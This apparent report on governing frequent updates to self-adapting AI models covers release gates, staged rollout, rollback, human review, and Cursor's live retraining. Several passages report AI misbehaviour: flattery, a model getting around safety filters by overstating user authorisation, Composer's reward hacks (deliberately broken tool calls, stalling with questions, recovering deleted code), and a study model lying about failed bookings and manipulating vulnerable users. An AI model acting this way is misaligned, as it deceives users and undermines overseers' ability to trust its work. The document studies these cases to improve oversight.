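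New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, imposes the same duty in almost the same words. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

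Neither law defines "substantially modified". Large developers must instead publicly explain how they decide. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives no numerical threshold. For models under the EU's AI Act, it treats further training that materially changes a model's capabilities as a possible reason to update the risk report. It also allows lighter tests when OpenAI releases an updated model, and commits the company to deciding every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

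These laws don't necessarily favour batches, because ten small updates might each be too small to count as a substantial modification, while the same ten released together might count as one. Neither law specifies whether to measure the change from the previous release or from the last version that had a report. A developer who always compared with the previous release could transform a model in small steps without reporting on it, so comparing with the last reported version is the safer reading. Even a point release can lead to a dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

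Both laws apply only to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, far more than SEAL's small models needed. But the California law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, and so does New York's. A self-adapting model that started at $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations and used $10^{23}$ for each update would cross the threshold after about 100 updates.

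### The case for small, frequent updates

If a model gets worse after a single change, the developer knows what to examine. If it gets worse after a batch of ten, the developer has to search for the cause, and in the meantime must either leave users with the problem or roll back the whole batch. In the example with nine good updates and one bad one, rolling everything back removes a loss of 1.5 points but also gives up gains of 4.5 points.

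*HarnessEvolve* (2026) describes a system that works through small groups of tasks and accepts a change only if it improves accuracy on the current group without reducing it on a number of earlier ones. The system saves each accepted version, so a developer can return to the last one before a fault appeared. If a version combines ten changes, the developer can't return to a version with only some of them.

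Frequent updates also keep the evidence up to date. In a batch of ten, a developer usually tests each update against the same current model, but releases it together with nine other changes. The data also goes out of date, because it records the mistakes of a model that users may no longer have. This is much less of a problem for Cursor, which can retrain its coding model every five hours, than for a company that waits ten weeks.

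Batching also makes users wait for improvements that are ready. If one update passes its tests each day and the developer releases ten at a time, the average update waits four and a half days. This delay matters little for a gain of 0.3 points but much more for a fix to a dangerous fault. That is a good reason to release urgent fixes on their own.

### Choosing a batch size

A developer can start by weighing the cost of a release against the cost of waiting. Let $F$ be the fixed cost of a release, $r$ the number of updates per day that pass the individual checks, and $v$ the value to users of having one more update in use for a day. With $k$ updates per batch, a release happens every $k/r$ days, and on average $(k-1)/2$ finished updates are waiting. The daily cost is

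$$C(k) = \frac{Fr}{k} + \frac{v(k-1)}{2},$$

which is lowest at

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{2Fr}{v}}.$$

Businesses use the same formula to decide how much stock to order at a time. In an invented example where a release costs $20,000, two updates pass each day and each is worth $200 a day, the best batch contains 20 updates, released every ten days. If automation cuts the cost of a release to $50, the best batch is a single update. One company may therefore sensibly release every few hours and another every few months. The estimate doesn't need to be precise, since a batch of 10 or 40 in the first case would raise the daily cost by only about a quarter.

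The batch must also be large enough for the gate to detect its gain. With 500 problems and 10% disagreement, the smallest gain the gate can detect is 3.5 points, so a batch needs at least 12 updates that gain 0.3 points each. To release three such updates at a time, a developer would need about 7,600 problems.

Interactions between updates limit how large a batch should be. To measure them, the developer can assemble a few trial batches of different sizes and compare each batch's combined gain with the sum of its updates' separate gains, using as many test problems as is practical. If the separate gains of ten updates add up to 3 points but the batch gains only 1, it is better to use smaller batches or to combine updates that affect different parts of the model's work. Changes to safety behaviour, or to what the training rewards, should be released alone whatever batch size the formula gives,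 because they can affect almost everything the model does.

### Finding the culprit in a failed batch

A batch that shows no clear gain may still be an improvement, since a test with 80% power misses a fifth of the gains it was designed to detect. It is worth testing the batch once more on new problems before splitting it up, as long as the error limit covers both tests together.

If the batch has broken something specific, the developer can find the cause by repeatedly splitting the batch in half. Suppose the hospital's assistant receives eight updates, and the combined version gets 14 dose checks wrong that the current version gets right. The developer needs to run just those 14 checks, a few times each, on versions with only some of the updates.

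| Updates in the trial version | Are the dose checks broken? | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | No | E, F, G, H |
| E, F | Yes | E, F |
| E | No | F |

Three trial versions are enough to identify F, if one update is responsible. With 16 updates it would take four.

Sometimes each half works alone but the whole batch fails, because updates in different halves conflict. The developer can then keep A to D and add the others gradually. If adding E and F breaks the dose checks but adding E alone doesn't, F is part of the conflict. Testing F with parts of the first half then shows which update it conflicts with. For eight updates, this takes about six trial versions, whereas testing every pair would take 28.

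Halving works less well when a bad update does slight damage across many problems. If nine updates each gain 0.5 points and one loses 1.5, the half with the bad update still gains 0.5 points overall, so comparing it with the incumbent doesn't reveal the loss. The other half gains 2.5 points, so the developer should compare the halves with each other. If their results differ on 10% of problems, a test on 1,500 problems would identify the worse half more than 99% of the time.

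To find which update in a batch caused a problem, the developer must be able to build versions with only some of the updates. This is easy when the updates are a list of instructions, but changes to a training process, like those OpenAI combines, require a new training run for each trial version. If the update was a single training run on user feedback, the developer can search for the cause only by training again with some of the data removed.

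Removing the harmful update leaves a batch of seven that nobody has tested together. Eight updates can make 255 different batches, and the one that scores best may do so by luck. The final version therefore has to pass the gate on new problems.

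## Human review and staged release

An update can pass every automatic test and still have a fault that nobody wrote a test for. Developers therefore usually have staff try the new version, then release it to a small share of users first. If nothing goes wrong, they gradually widen the share, which is called a staged release. If something does go wrong, they can return users to the previous version, which is called a rollback. OpenAI had most of this process in place in April 2025, when it released the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

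### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

OpenAI described its release procedure on May 2, 2025, a week after the failure. It treats its automatic tests as a proxy for usefulness. Staff experts also try out each new version, in sessions they informally call "vibe checks", to catch problems that other tests might miss. Safety tests can block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI was extending its tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. Finally, an A/B test on a small share of users compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns.

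The April update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

The automatic test results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for flattery. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions,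 and it chose to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday, April 25. Staff monitored user feedback and internal signals for the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that there was a problem with the model's behaviour. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation). This quickly reduced much of the harm. The full rollback began on Monday, April 28, and took about 24 hours.

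| Check | What it could detect | Why it didn't stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Losses in the skills they measured | None of them measured flattery |
| Safety tests | Help for malicious users, bad answers about suicide or health | Flattery harms ordinary users, often in ordinary conversations |
| Expert testers | Changes in behaviour that nobody had thought to measure | They noticed a change but didn't identify it, and had no power to block the launch |
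| A/B test | Whether users liked the answers | Many people like answers that agree with them |

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which the training had also rewarded. A good result therefore partly showed that the training had worked as designed. The decision to release an update needs at least some evidence that was not used to train it, and here that evidence came from the testers.

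OpenAI promised that problems with behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also began adding tests for flattery to the release process and planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. Letting behaviour problems block a launch is the most important change, because testers had already noticed that something was off and the model was launched anyway.

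### Later failures at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs in the systems that run its Claude models. The models' weights stayed the same, but users got worse answers, as they would after a bad update. Anthropic's engineers normally make spot checks and deploy changes to small "canary" groups first, but neither step caught the bugs.

One bug, which began on August 5, 2025, sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. On August 29, a routine change to how requests were spread across servers made the bug more common, and at the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

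Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. User reports were confusing because some people had constant trouble while others noticed nothing. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those users hadn't reported, and adding reviewers would not have removed that limit.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, is closer to the subject of self-made updates. It covers three changes to the software and instructions around the model. In the first, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to freeze. Internal tests had shown a slight loss of intelligence and a large gain in speed. The problem was mainly that Anthropic had misjudged which of the two its users cared about more, not that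 the tests were wrong.

The second change was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude kept losing the reasons for its actions. Several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and daily use by Anthropic's staff did not catch the bug. An unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

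The third change was a single instruction telling Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions. After users complained, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for two models. An agent might write this kind of update for itself. The instruction is short and sensible, and a human reviewer would probably have approved it.

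| Change | Reached users | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | April 24, 2025 | April 28, 2025 (rollback began) | 4 |
| Requests to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4, 2025 | 30 |
| Stray characters | August 25, 2025 | September 2, 2025 | 8 |
| Less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10, 2026 | 15 |
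| Limits on length | April 16, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | 4 |

Obvious faults lasted days, while faults that were subtle or affected few people lasted weeks. The length limits were an exception, probably because engineers were already investigating complaints about the other two changes. Those complaints had been hard to interpret because each change affected different users at different times and the combined effect looked like ordinary variation.

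These cases only partly support OpenAI's conclusion that companies should trust their testers more. OpenAI's testers had noticed something, but spot checks and staff use at Anthropic had not revealed the faults, and the company credits users who sent in specific examples. A small group of insiders is a useful check, but it will miss faults that depend on how outsiders use the product. In response, Anthropic will have more of its staff use exactly the version the public gets, and will test every change to the instructions on each model separately. Changes that might make the model less intelligent will also go through a soak period, in which they stay in limited use before wider release.

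### How reliable human reviewers are

People can read only a tiny share of what a model writes. Suppose ten testers each spend two six-hour days on an update and need three minutes per conversation. They can review 2,400 conversations. If a fault appears in 1% of conversations and the testers recognise it half the time, they are almost certain to catch it at least once. If it appears in 0.01%, the chance is about 11%.

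Some important faults are very rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use caught the model getting around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This and related behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, so people reading responses at random would probably have missed it.

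Developers therefore use software to do most of the reading. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran it on more than 54,000 simulated tasks based on its staff's programming work, and the model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as OpenAI's Sol model. The ten testers in the example would need 45 working days to read that many records. They could easily read a few hundred flagged by a monitor, but they would then see only the kinds of fault the monitor is designed to detect. So it makes sense to also include a random sample of unflagged conversations.

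Reviewers also disagree with one another. On part of GDPval, for example, experts agreed only 71% of the time. If two equally accurate reviewers judge independently which of two answers is better, 71% agreement implies that each is right about 82% of the time. The majority vote of three such reviewers would be right about 92% of the time, and of five, about 96%.

Reviewers can disagree much more on harder questions. For the same system card, experts rated from 0 to 4 how much Mythos 5.1 would help someone trying to develop a chemical or biological weapon. Two of the chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The ratings applied to scenarios that the experts had developed with the model, so some of the difference may come from the scenarios rather than the experts' judgment. But a company that asked only one of them could have reached either conclusion.

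Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If they all pay attention to tone, as some of OpenAI's testers did, five reviewers may miss the same fault that one would. Expertise matters too. Anthropic's red teamers, who try to get harmful results out of a model, found that Mythos 5.1 proposed overly optimistic plans and readily corrected them when challenged. People who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others tended to carry those errors into later work. A reviewer from the wrong field may therefore approve an update that has made the model more persuasive but no more accurate.

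Time pressure limits what even good reviewers can find, and a day is too short for any group of people to examine a large model thoroughly. In February 2026, Anthropic staff spent 24 hours reviewing an early version of Claude Mythos Preview before the company allowed wide internal use, the first time it had held such a review. The model passed, but later internal use revealed problems in Anthropic's safety processes. A longer review might not have found them, since some faults appear only in real work.

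### What a tester's doubt is worth

One can reasonably object to giving such reviewers a veto. They are slow and inconsistent, and a company that stopped a release whenever someone felt uneasy would release very little. The GPT-4o testers were right, but companies rarely write post-mortems about updates that made testers uneasy and turned out fine, so this case doesn't show how often such unease is justified.

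An example with invented numbers shows why testers' doubts still matter. Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious fault that no test covers, and that testers feel something is wrong with 60% of these and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would flag 30 faulty ones and 95 sound ones. About three quarters of their warnings would be false alarms, but a warning would still raise the chance of a serious fault from 5% to 24%. Good test scores should hardly lower that figure, because the tests don't cover the fault. Holding a flagged update is right if releasing a faulty one would do more than about three times the harm of delaying a sound one.

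The delay can also be short, because the testers don't have to prove that their concerns are right. The developer can ask them which conversations bothered them, write a few hundred similar prompts, and have other people compare the two versions' answers without knowing which is which. In the GPT-4o case, that might have shown within days that the new version agreed with users more often.

The best argument for human review is that it finds faults the developer can then test for automatically. Each test can become part of the gate, so people don't have to notice the same fault again. OpenAI decided to do this for flattery, and Anthropic added an automatic check for unexpected characters after the August 2025 bug.

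Models can also do some of the reviewing. When Anthropic ran its automatic code reviewer on the changes that had caused the trouble in Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug that human reviewers had missed, as long as it was given all the relevant code. Opus 4.6 did not find it. This is encouraging, but it was only one bug, in code that Anthropic already knew was faulty, and the test does not show how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise in normal use.

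### Who approves a release, and on what evidence

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, gives a central role to an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer. According to the 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, experts write up their findings, collect comments from colleagues and send the material to this officer. The officer then makes the final decision on how the model changes the company's latest risk assessment, which is a narrower decision than whether to release the model.

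Outside tests of Mythos 5.1 contributed to Anthropic's decisions about risk and launch. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, went to the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and it approves the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of changes to the policy.

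The evidence is becoming harder to interpret. Mythos Preview scored so high on many of the most objective tests that Anthropic could no longer learn much from them. The company had to rely more on trends and on its staff's reports about the model, which it calls inherently subjective and not necessarily reliable. The commentator Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that the later risk assessments still come down to "vibes". He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, but he disputes Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.2 doesn't cross its threshold for speeding up AI research. He also wants the company to state what score would have crossed the threshold for biological weapons. This is the same principle as fixing a gate's limits before seeing the results, and it is just as important when a person makes the decision.

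However, human reviewers can accept trade-offs that a simple gate would reject. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on an automated check of overall misbehaviour, and it gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A rule that allowed no regressions would have blocked its release. Anthropic released it after finding that safety instructions in its own chat application improved how the model handled such requests. That may well have been sensible, but people can talk themselves into accepting a regression in the same way. It helps if the approver has to write down why each measured loss is acceptable.

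About ten weeks passed between the releases of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. That is enough time for a company to collect expert opinions and outside tests, which it could not do for a model that changed every day.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release can reveal faults that depend on how real people use a model, and it limits how many people they affect. A developer might start with 1% of users, then go to 10%, then to everyone. The users who get the update early should be a random sample, so that the developer can compare them fairly with those who still have the old version. Deciding in advance what would stop the release also helps, because people who want to launch tend to explain away bad results afterwards.

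Detecting a rare fault requires many answers. Suppose users complain about 1% of normal answers and 10% of faulty ones. A bug that affects 0.8% of answers, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, would raise the complaint rate from 1% to only 1.07%. To detect that reliably, the first group would have to receive about 120,000 answers, even with unlimited data on the old version. If the bug affected 16% of answers, as it did at its later peak, about 400 answers would be enough. Each stage therefore has to last until the group has produced enough data.

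OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update was a first stage, but the rollout to everyone else took only about a day. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people to the update, but it might not have stopped it by itself, because the ratings would still have looked good. Someone would also have had to read what users were writing and act on it.

Companies now also stage releases to reduce the risk of misuse. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations and planned to give it to paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Before the launch, OpenAI had announced that a group of testers would get the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities first, so the company would know who had the most dangerous abilities. This kind of staging reveals less about how the model will behave with the public, since security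 specialists are not a random sample of users. OpenAI also added automatic monitoring of all outside use in which Astra operates tools, so checking continues after the last stage.

Some harms appear too late to be caught in a release stage of any reasonable length. OpenAI has said that flattery can raise concerns about emotional over-reliance. Such reliance may take months to develop, while an A/B test over a few days measures only first impressions. If a harm takes 60 days to appear and the developer releases an update every day, 60 newer updates will be in use by then, and it will be very hard to tell which update caused the harm.

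One remedy is to keep a small random group of users on an old version for several months. If people with the current version are then doing worse than this group, the developer knows that a change made in between was harmful and can start looking for it. However, the group has to wait for improvements. Fixes for dangerous faults should still go to everyone at once, so the old version can't stay completely unchanged.

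### Rolling back

A rollback works only if the old version is still available and someone has practised restoring it. OpenAI needed about a day to roll back GPT-4o safely, which is slow if the model is giving harmful advice. Changing the system prompt took effect sooner and gave the company time to complete the rollback. But a prompt change like this is itself an untested update, so it shouldn't stay in place for long.

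Undoing a change can also expose older problems. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a bug that sometimes made Claude miss the most likely next word. In August 2025 they removed it, believing they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug. A self-adapting model could run into the same trouble if someone withdraws an update that later updates depend on.

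A rollback doesn't help users who have already acted on bad advice. The fix may also be temporary, because a self-adapting model learns from its own use. If the model flattered people for four days, their thumbs-up ratings from those days may still be in its training data after the rollback, and the next update could bring the flattery back. The developer has to remove that data as well, which requires a record of which version produced each conversation.

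### Designs that end in human approval

A self-improving system can run automatically until it has a candidate update, then wait for a person to review it. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) describe such a design in detail in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*. Their program, Tantular Cyber, looks for security flaws in code. Conventional scanners produce the findings, and a small language model only explains them in Indonesian. The self-improvement loop would improve the model without changing the scanners.

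In an isolated research environment, the loop first tries the changes that need the fewest resources, starting with the wording of the prompt and then the evidence given to the model. It moves on to extra training, and finally to direct edits of the weights, only if the earlier changes prove insufficient. Software or an AI system proposes the changes but has access only to development problems. An independent evaluator controls the reserved problems and the graders. A review board then decides whether to make the new version the default, offer it as an option or reject it. Nobody may be the only reviewer of their own research.

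The board sees only candidates that have passed several automatic checks. Among other requirements, a candidate must do no worse overall on the safety checks, leak none of the secrets the researchers planted, and leave the scanners' findings byte-for-byte identical. A candidate can become the default only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its gain exceeds a minimum set in advance. If only the estimated gain exceeds that minimum, users can choose to switch the candidate on. The evaluator also tests each candidate on a second, differently constructed set of problems, and tests it with its change removed.

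Ghifiardi and Rachman have not yet run the loop, so nobody knows how well the board would decide. Their preparatory work shows why the board needs more than a score. A shorter prompt appeared to raise the share of explanations that matched the evidence from 56% to 72%, but the scoring excluded 8 of the 80 explanations because they cited nothing. Counting those as failures lowers the 72% to 65%. The shorter prompt also made the advice on fixing flaws worse in 12 cases and better in none, so the researchers rejected the prompt.

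Another problem arose during one comparison, when the software that ran the models automatically replaced two of the model files. Some answers therefore came from a different file than the others, which no reviewer would notice by reading them. The new protocol now records a digital fingerprint of the model with every answer. Without something like this, a board could approve one version and release another.

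The design's best feature may be that a wrong approval could do little damage. A bad update could produce misleading explanations, but it could not hide a security flaw, because the scanners determine what is reported. A general assistant has no such separation, so its reviewers have much more to check, and a wrong approval could do more damage.

Fan and colleagues, whose model edits its own weights, also want a person to confirm each new version after an evaluation "for safety as well as for the task". But they hope that anyone who can tell a model what goes wrong will be able to have it repair itself. These goals are hard to combine because most users aren't qualified to judge whether an edit is safe, and if a proper review takes two hours, one expert can confirm only three models in a six-hour day.

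One of their experiments shows what a careful reviewer could contribute. The researchers damaged one matrix (a block of weights) in a copy of the model, which then solved none of 200 test problems. The undamaged model examined the copy, correctly identified the damaged matrix and wrote a repair that changed it and 19 others. The repaired copy solved 33% of the problems. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, the copy solved 55%, close to the undamaged model's 58.5%. A person who saw only the rise from 0% to 33% would have approved the full repair without learning that the 19 other changes lowered the score.

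## When updates ship without a person approving each one

In March 2026, Cursor described releasing a new version of its coding model Composer as often as every five hours. Careful human review of a large model takes days, so this is the best counterexample to the idea that a person has to examine every update.

### How Cursor retrains on its users

Cursor first used the method on Tab, the part of its editor that predicts a programmer's next change. The user presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to reject it, so the reaction comes within seconds. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

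$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by showing nothing when $p$ is below 25%.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, users accepted about as many suggestions as before but saw fewer bad ones. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and each round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. A faulty version could therefore have handled 25 to 33 million requests before the next one replaced it, though a programmer needs little more than a glance to dismiss a bad suggestion.

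Composer does larger jobs, such as reading files, running commands and editing code across a project. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated programming environments, but a user is much harder to simulate than a computer. Jackson and colleagues therefore added training on real use, in a repeating cycle:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and turns the responses into rewards.
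3. The training software adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting data on it.

The speed keeps these reactions current. If a reviewer took a day to approve each version, the cycle would take 29 hours instead of 5, or Cursor would have to train on outdated reactions.

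Most of the training still uses simulated tasks. In the interview published by Sequoia Capital, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies computing infrastructure for Composer, explains that the model can attempt a simulated task 16 or even 128 times, so that training can compare the attempts. With a real user, the model gets one attempt, and a bad one gives a customer a bad experience. Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, adds that people won't use a poor model, so it has to be good before training on real use can start.

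Jackson and colleagues don't say whether a person approves each version. They write, "If the results are good, we deploy the checkpoint," which could mean that an engineer reads the scores or that a program applies a threshold. With several releases a day, an engineer could look over a page of results but couldn't spend days talking to the model, as OpenAI's testers do. Either way, people chose the reward, built the tests and repaired the training when it went wrong.

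### What the A/B test can show

Cursor reports the results of an A/B test on Composer 1.5 in Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for the user.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but Jackson and colleagues don't report sample sizes, error bars or how many updates the comparison covers. Suppose 80% of edits normally stay in the code and the first figure is a relative change. The gain would then be 1.8 points, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 6,000 edits in each group, which Cursor could easily collect. But if the gain built up over 20 updates, each added only about 0.1%, and detecting the gain from a single update would take about 2.4 million edits in each group.

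Cursor's tests are meant to catch significant regressions, and they probably can't show that each new version is better. The A/B test measures the combined improvement from many updates. This division makes sense if Cursor keeps comparing new versions with a much older one. Otherwise, many losses too small for the tests to detect could add up, as in bio-creep.

### Is Cursor still doing this?

Cassano confirmed the practice in spring 2026, a few weeks after Composer 2 launched. He said Cursor used signs that a user was "happy or sad" with the model's work and shipped a new version every few hours. Cursor was trying to shorten the interval but expected to lengthen it later, because users take longer to react when the model does longer tasks.

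Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May, describes that model's simulated training in detail but doesn't mention training on live use. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, and on November 30 it renamed the product Grok Build. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) covers the new name and the rewritten software but not how the company trains its models. Cursor was certainly updating Composer by training on live use in spring 2026, but it is unclear whether SpaceX still does so in December.

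### Two reward hacks and what found them

In the first reward hack, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer uses tool calls to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so these failures never brought a negative reward.

Suppose a success earns a reward of 1, a failure −1 and a broken call 0. A task with a 20% chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.6, so Composer scores better on average by making a broken call than by attempting the task. The same incentive teaches Tab to show nothing when it is unsure, which is what Cursor wants. But someone who has asked Composer to fix a bug gets an error instead of an attempt. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

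The second hack was subtler. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. These questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, so a single conversation would rarely reveal the hack. The reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing, so without a correction the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

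This hack could even have improved the first figure in the A/B test. Suppose Composer gets 80 easy requests, where 95% of its edits stay in the code, and 20 hard ones, where 50% do. If it makes an edit for every request, 86 of 100 edits stay. If it asks a question instead of editing for half of the hard requests, 81 of 90 stay. The rate rises from 86% to 90%, but users get five fewer useful edits. Anyone who reads the persistence rate also needs to know how many edits the model made.

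Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the first hack, the broken calls, but they credit monitoring with finding the second. They don't credit user complaints or the regression tests with finding either. An alarm on the share of conversations that the training software discards would probably have caught the first hack, and an alarm on the share of responses with edits would have caught the second. It is better to leave both quantities out of the reward.

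### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, but they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark reveals the problem. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get work done. If the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition, and each attempted hack shows developers a problem to fix.

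This argument has some merit. Real use has no answer key to leak, and when real use is the test, a model can't behave better in the test than in real use. When code won't run, the programmer usually notices and complains. But developers can also catch cheating in simulations. Composer 2.5 found ways around some of its simulated tasks, which required it to rebuild features deleted from a program. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a programming interface. Cursor found these hacks with monitoring agents, without help from users.

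The bigger weakness is the assumption that the reward captures what users want. Users presumably disliked Composer's broken calls, but their dislike had no effect because Cursor threw those examples away. In other cases, users don't notice that anything is wrong.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip but the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the tool calls and tended to rate the model badly if it admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. A coding agent could similarly claim to have run tests that it didn't run when its user doesn't check.

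In another setting, users described harmful urges, such as taking drugs, and gave the model high ratings for encouraging them. The model learned to do so even when only 2% of users gave such ratings. It used information about users to identify this group and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety training improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation.

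These users were simulated, and their descriptions included traits such as gullibility or overdependence on the chatbot, which probably made them easier to identify than real people. The model is also old and small. But the experiment shows why having many satisfied users does little to protect a vulnerable few. If 2% of users raise their rating from two stars to five and nobody else changes theirs, the average rises by 0.06 stars, so the harm looks like a slight improvement.

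Real people also reward flattery. In an experiment with hypothetical conflicts, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that flattering replies raised people's ratings of response quality by 0.63 points and their intention to return by 0.82 points, but lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.34 points. A gate that used the ratings would favour the flattering model, and its data would not show the damage to the relationship. The GPT-4o update passed its A/B test for much the same reason.

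Cursor's argument therefore works for faults that users notice quickly and dislike, as long as the reward includes their reaction. Many programming faults are of this kind, but a security hole may take months to come to light, and Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor has also considered tailoring Composer to particular organisations, which would leave each version with far fewer users to reveal a problem.

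### A gate driven by live ratings

Few developers have Cursor's traffic. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce the Tab method, with an A/B test in which the new model would replace the old one only if users accepted more of its suggestions. The team didn't have enough real users, so it had another language model rate the suggestions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's rating rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, above the 6.5 of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. Some of that gain may come from learning to produce suggestions that the judge rates highly, and a test with real programmers would have shown whether they found the suggestions better too.

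*Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (Costa, 2025) proposes a gate for a system with less traffic. After a conversation, a language model reviews it and suggests an edit to the assistant's instructions, its record of user preferences or its tools. The edit takes effect immediately. The gate then compares users' one-to-five-star ratings from the next $N$ conversations with those from the previous $N$. With the usual settings, an edit stays only if the average rating rises by at least 0.05 stars and an edit with no effect would produce a rise that large at most 5% of the time. If the edit fails, the language model can try once to repair it. If it fails again, the system automatically returns to the last accepted version. Administrators don't have to approve edits, but they can veto an accepted one for a limited time.

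If ratings have a standard deviation of one star, the rule needs about 4,900 ratings before the edit and as many after it to detect a true gain of 0.05 stars with 80% power. A harmful edit and its failed repair could then affect almost 10,000 conversations before the rollback. Smaller windows allow an earlier rollback, but with them the rule can detect only large gains.

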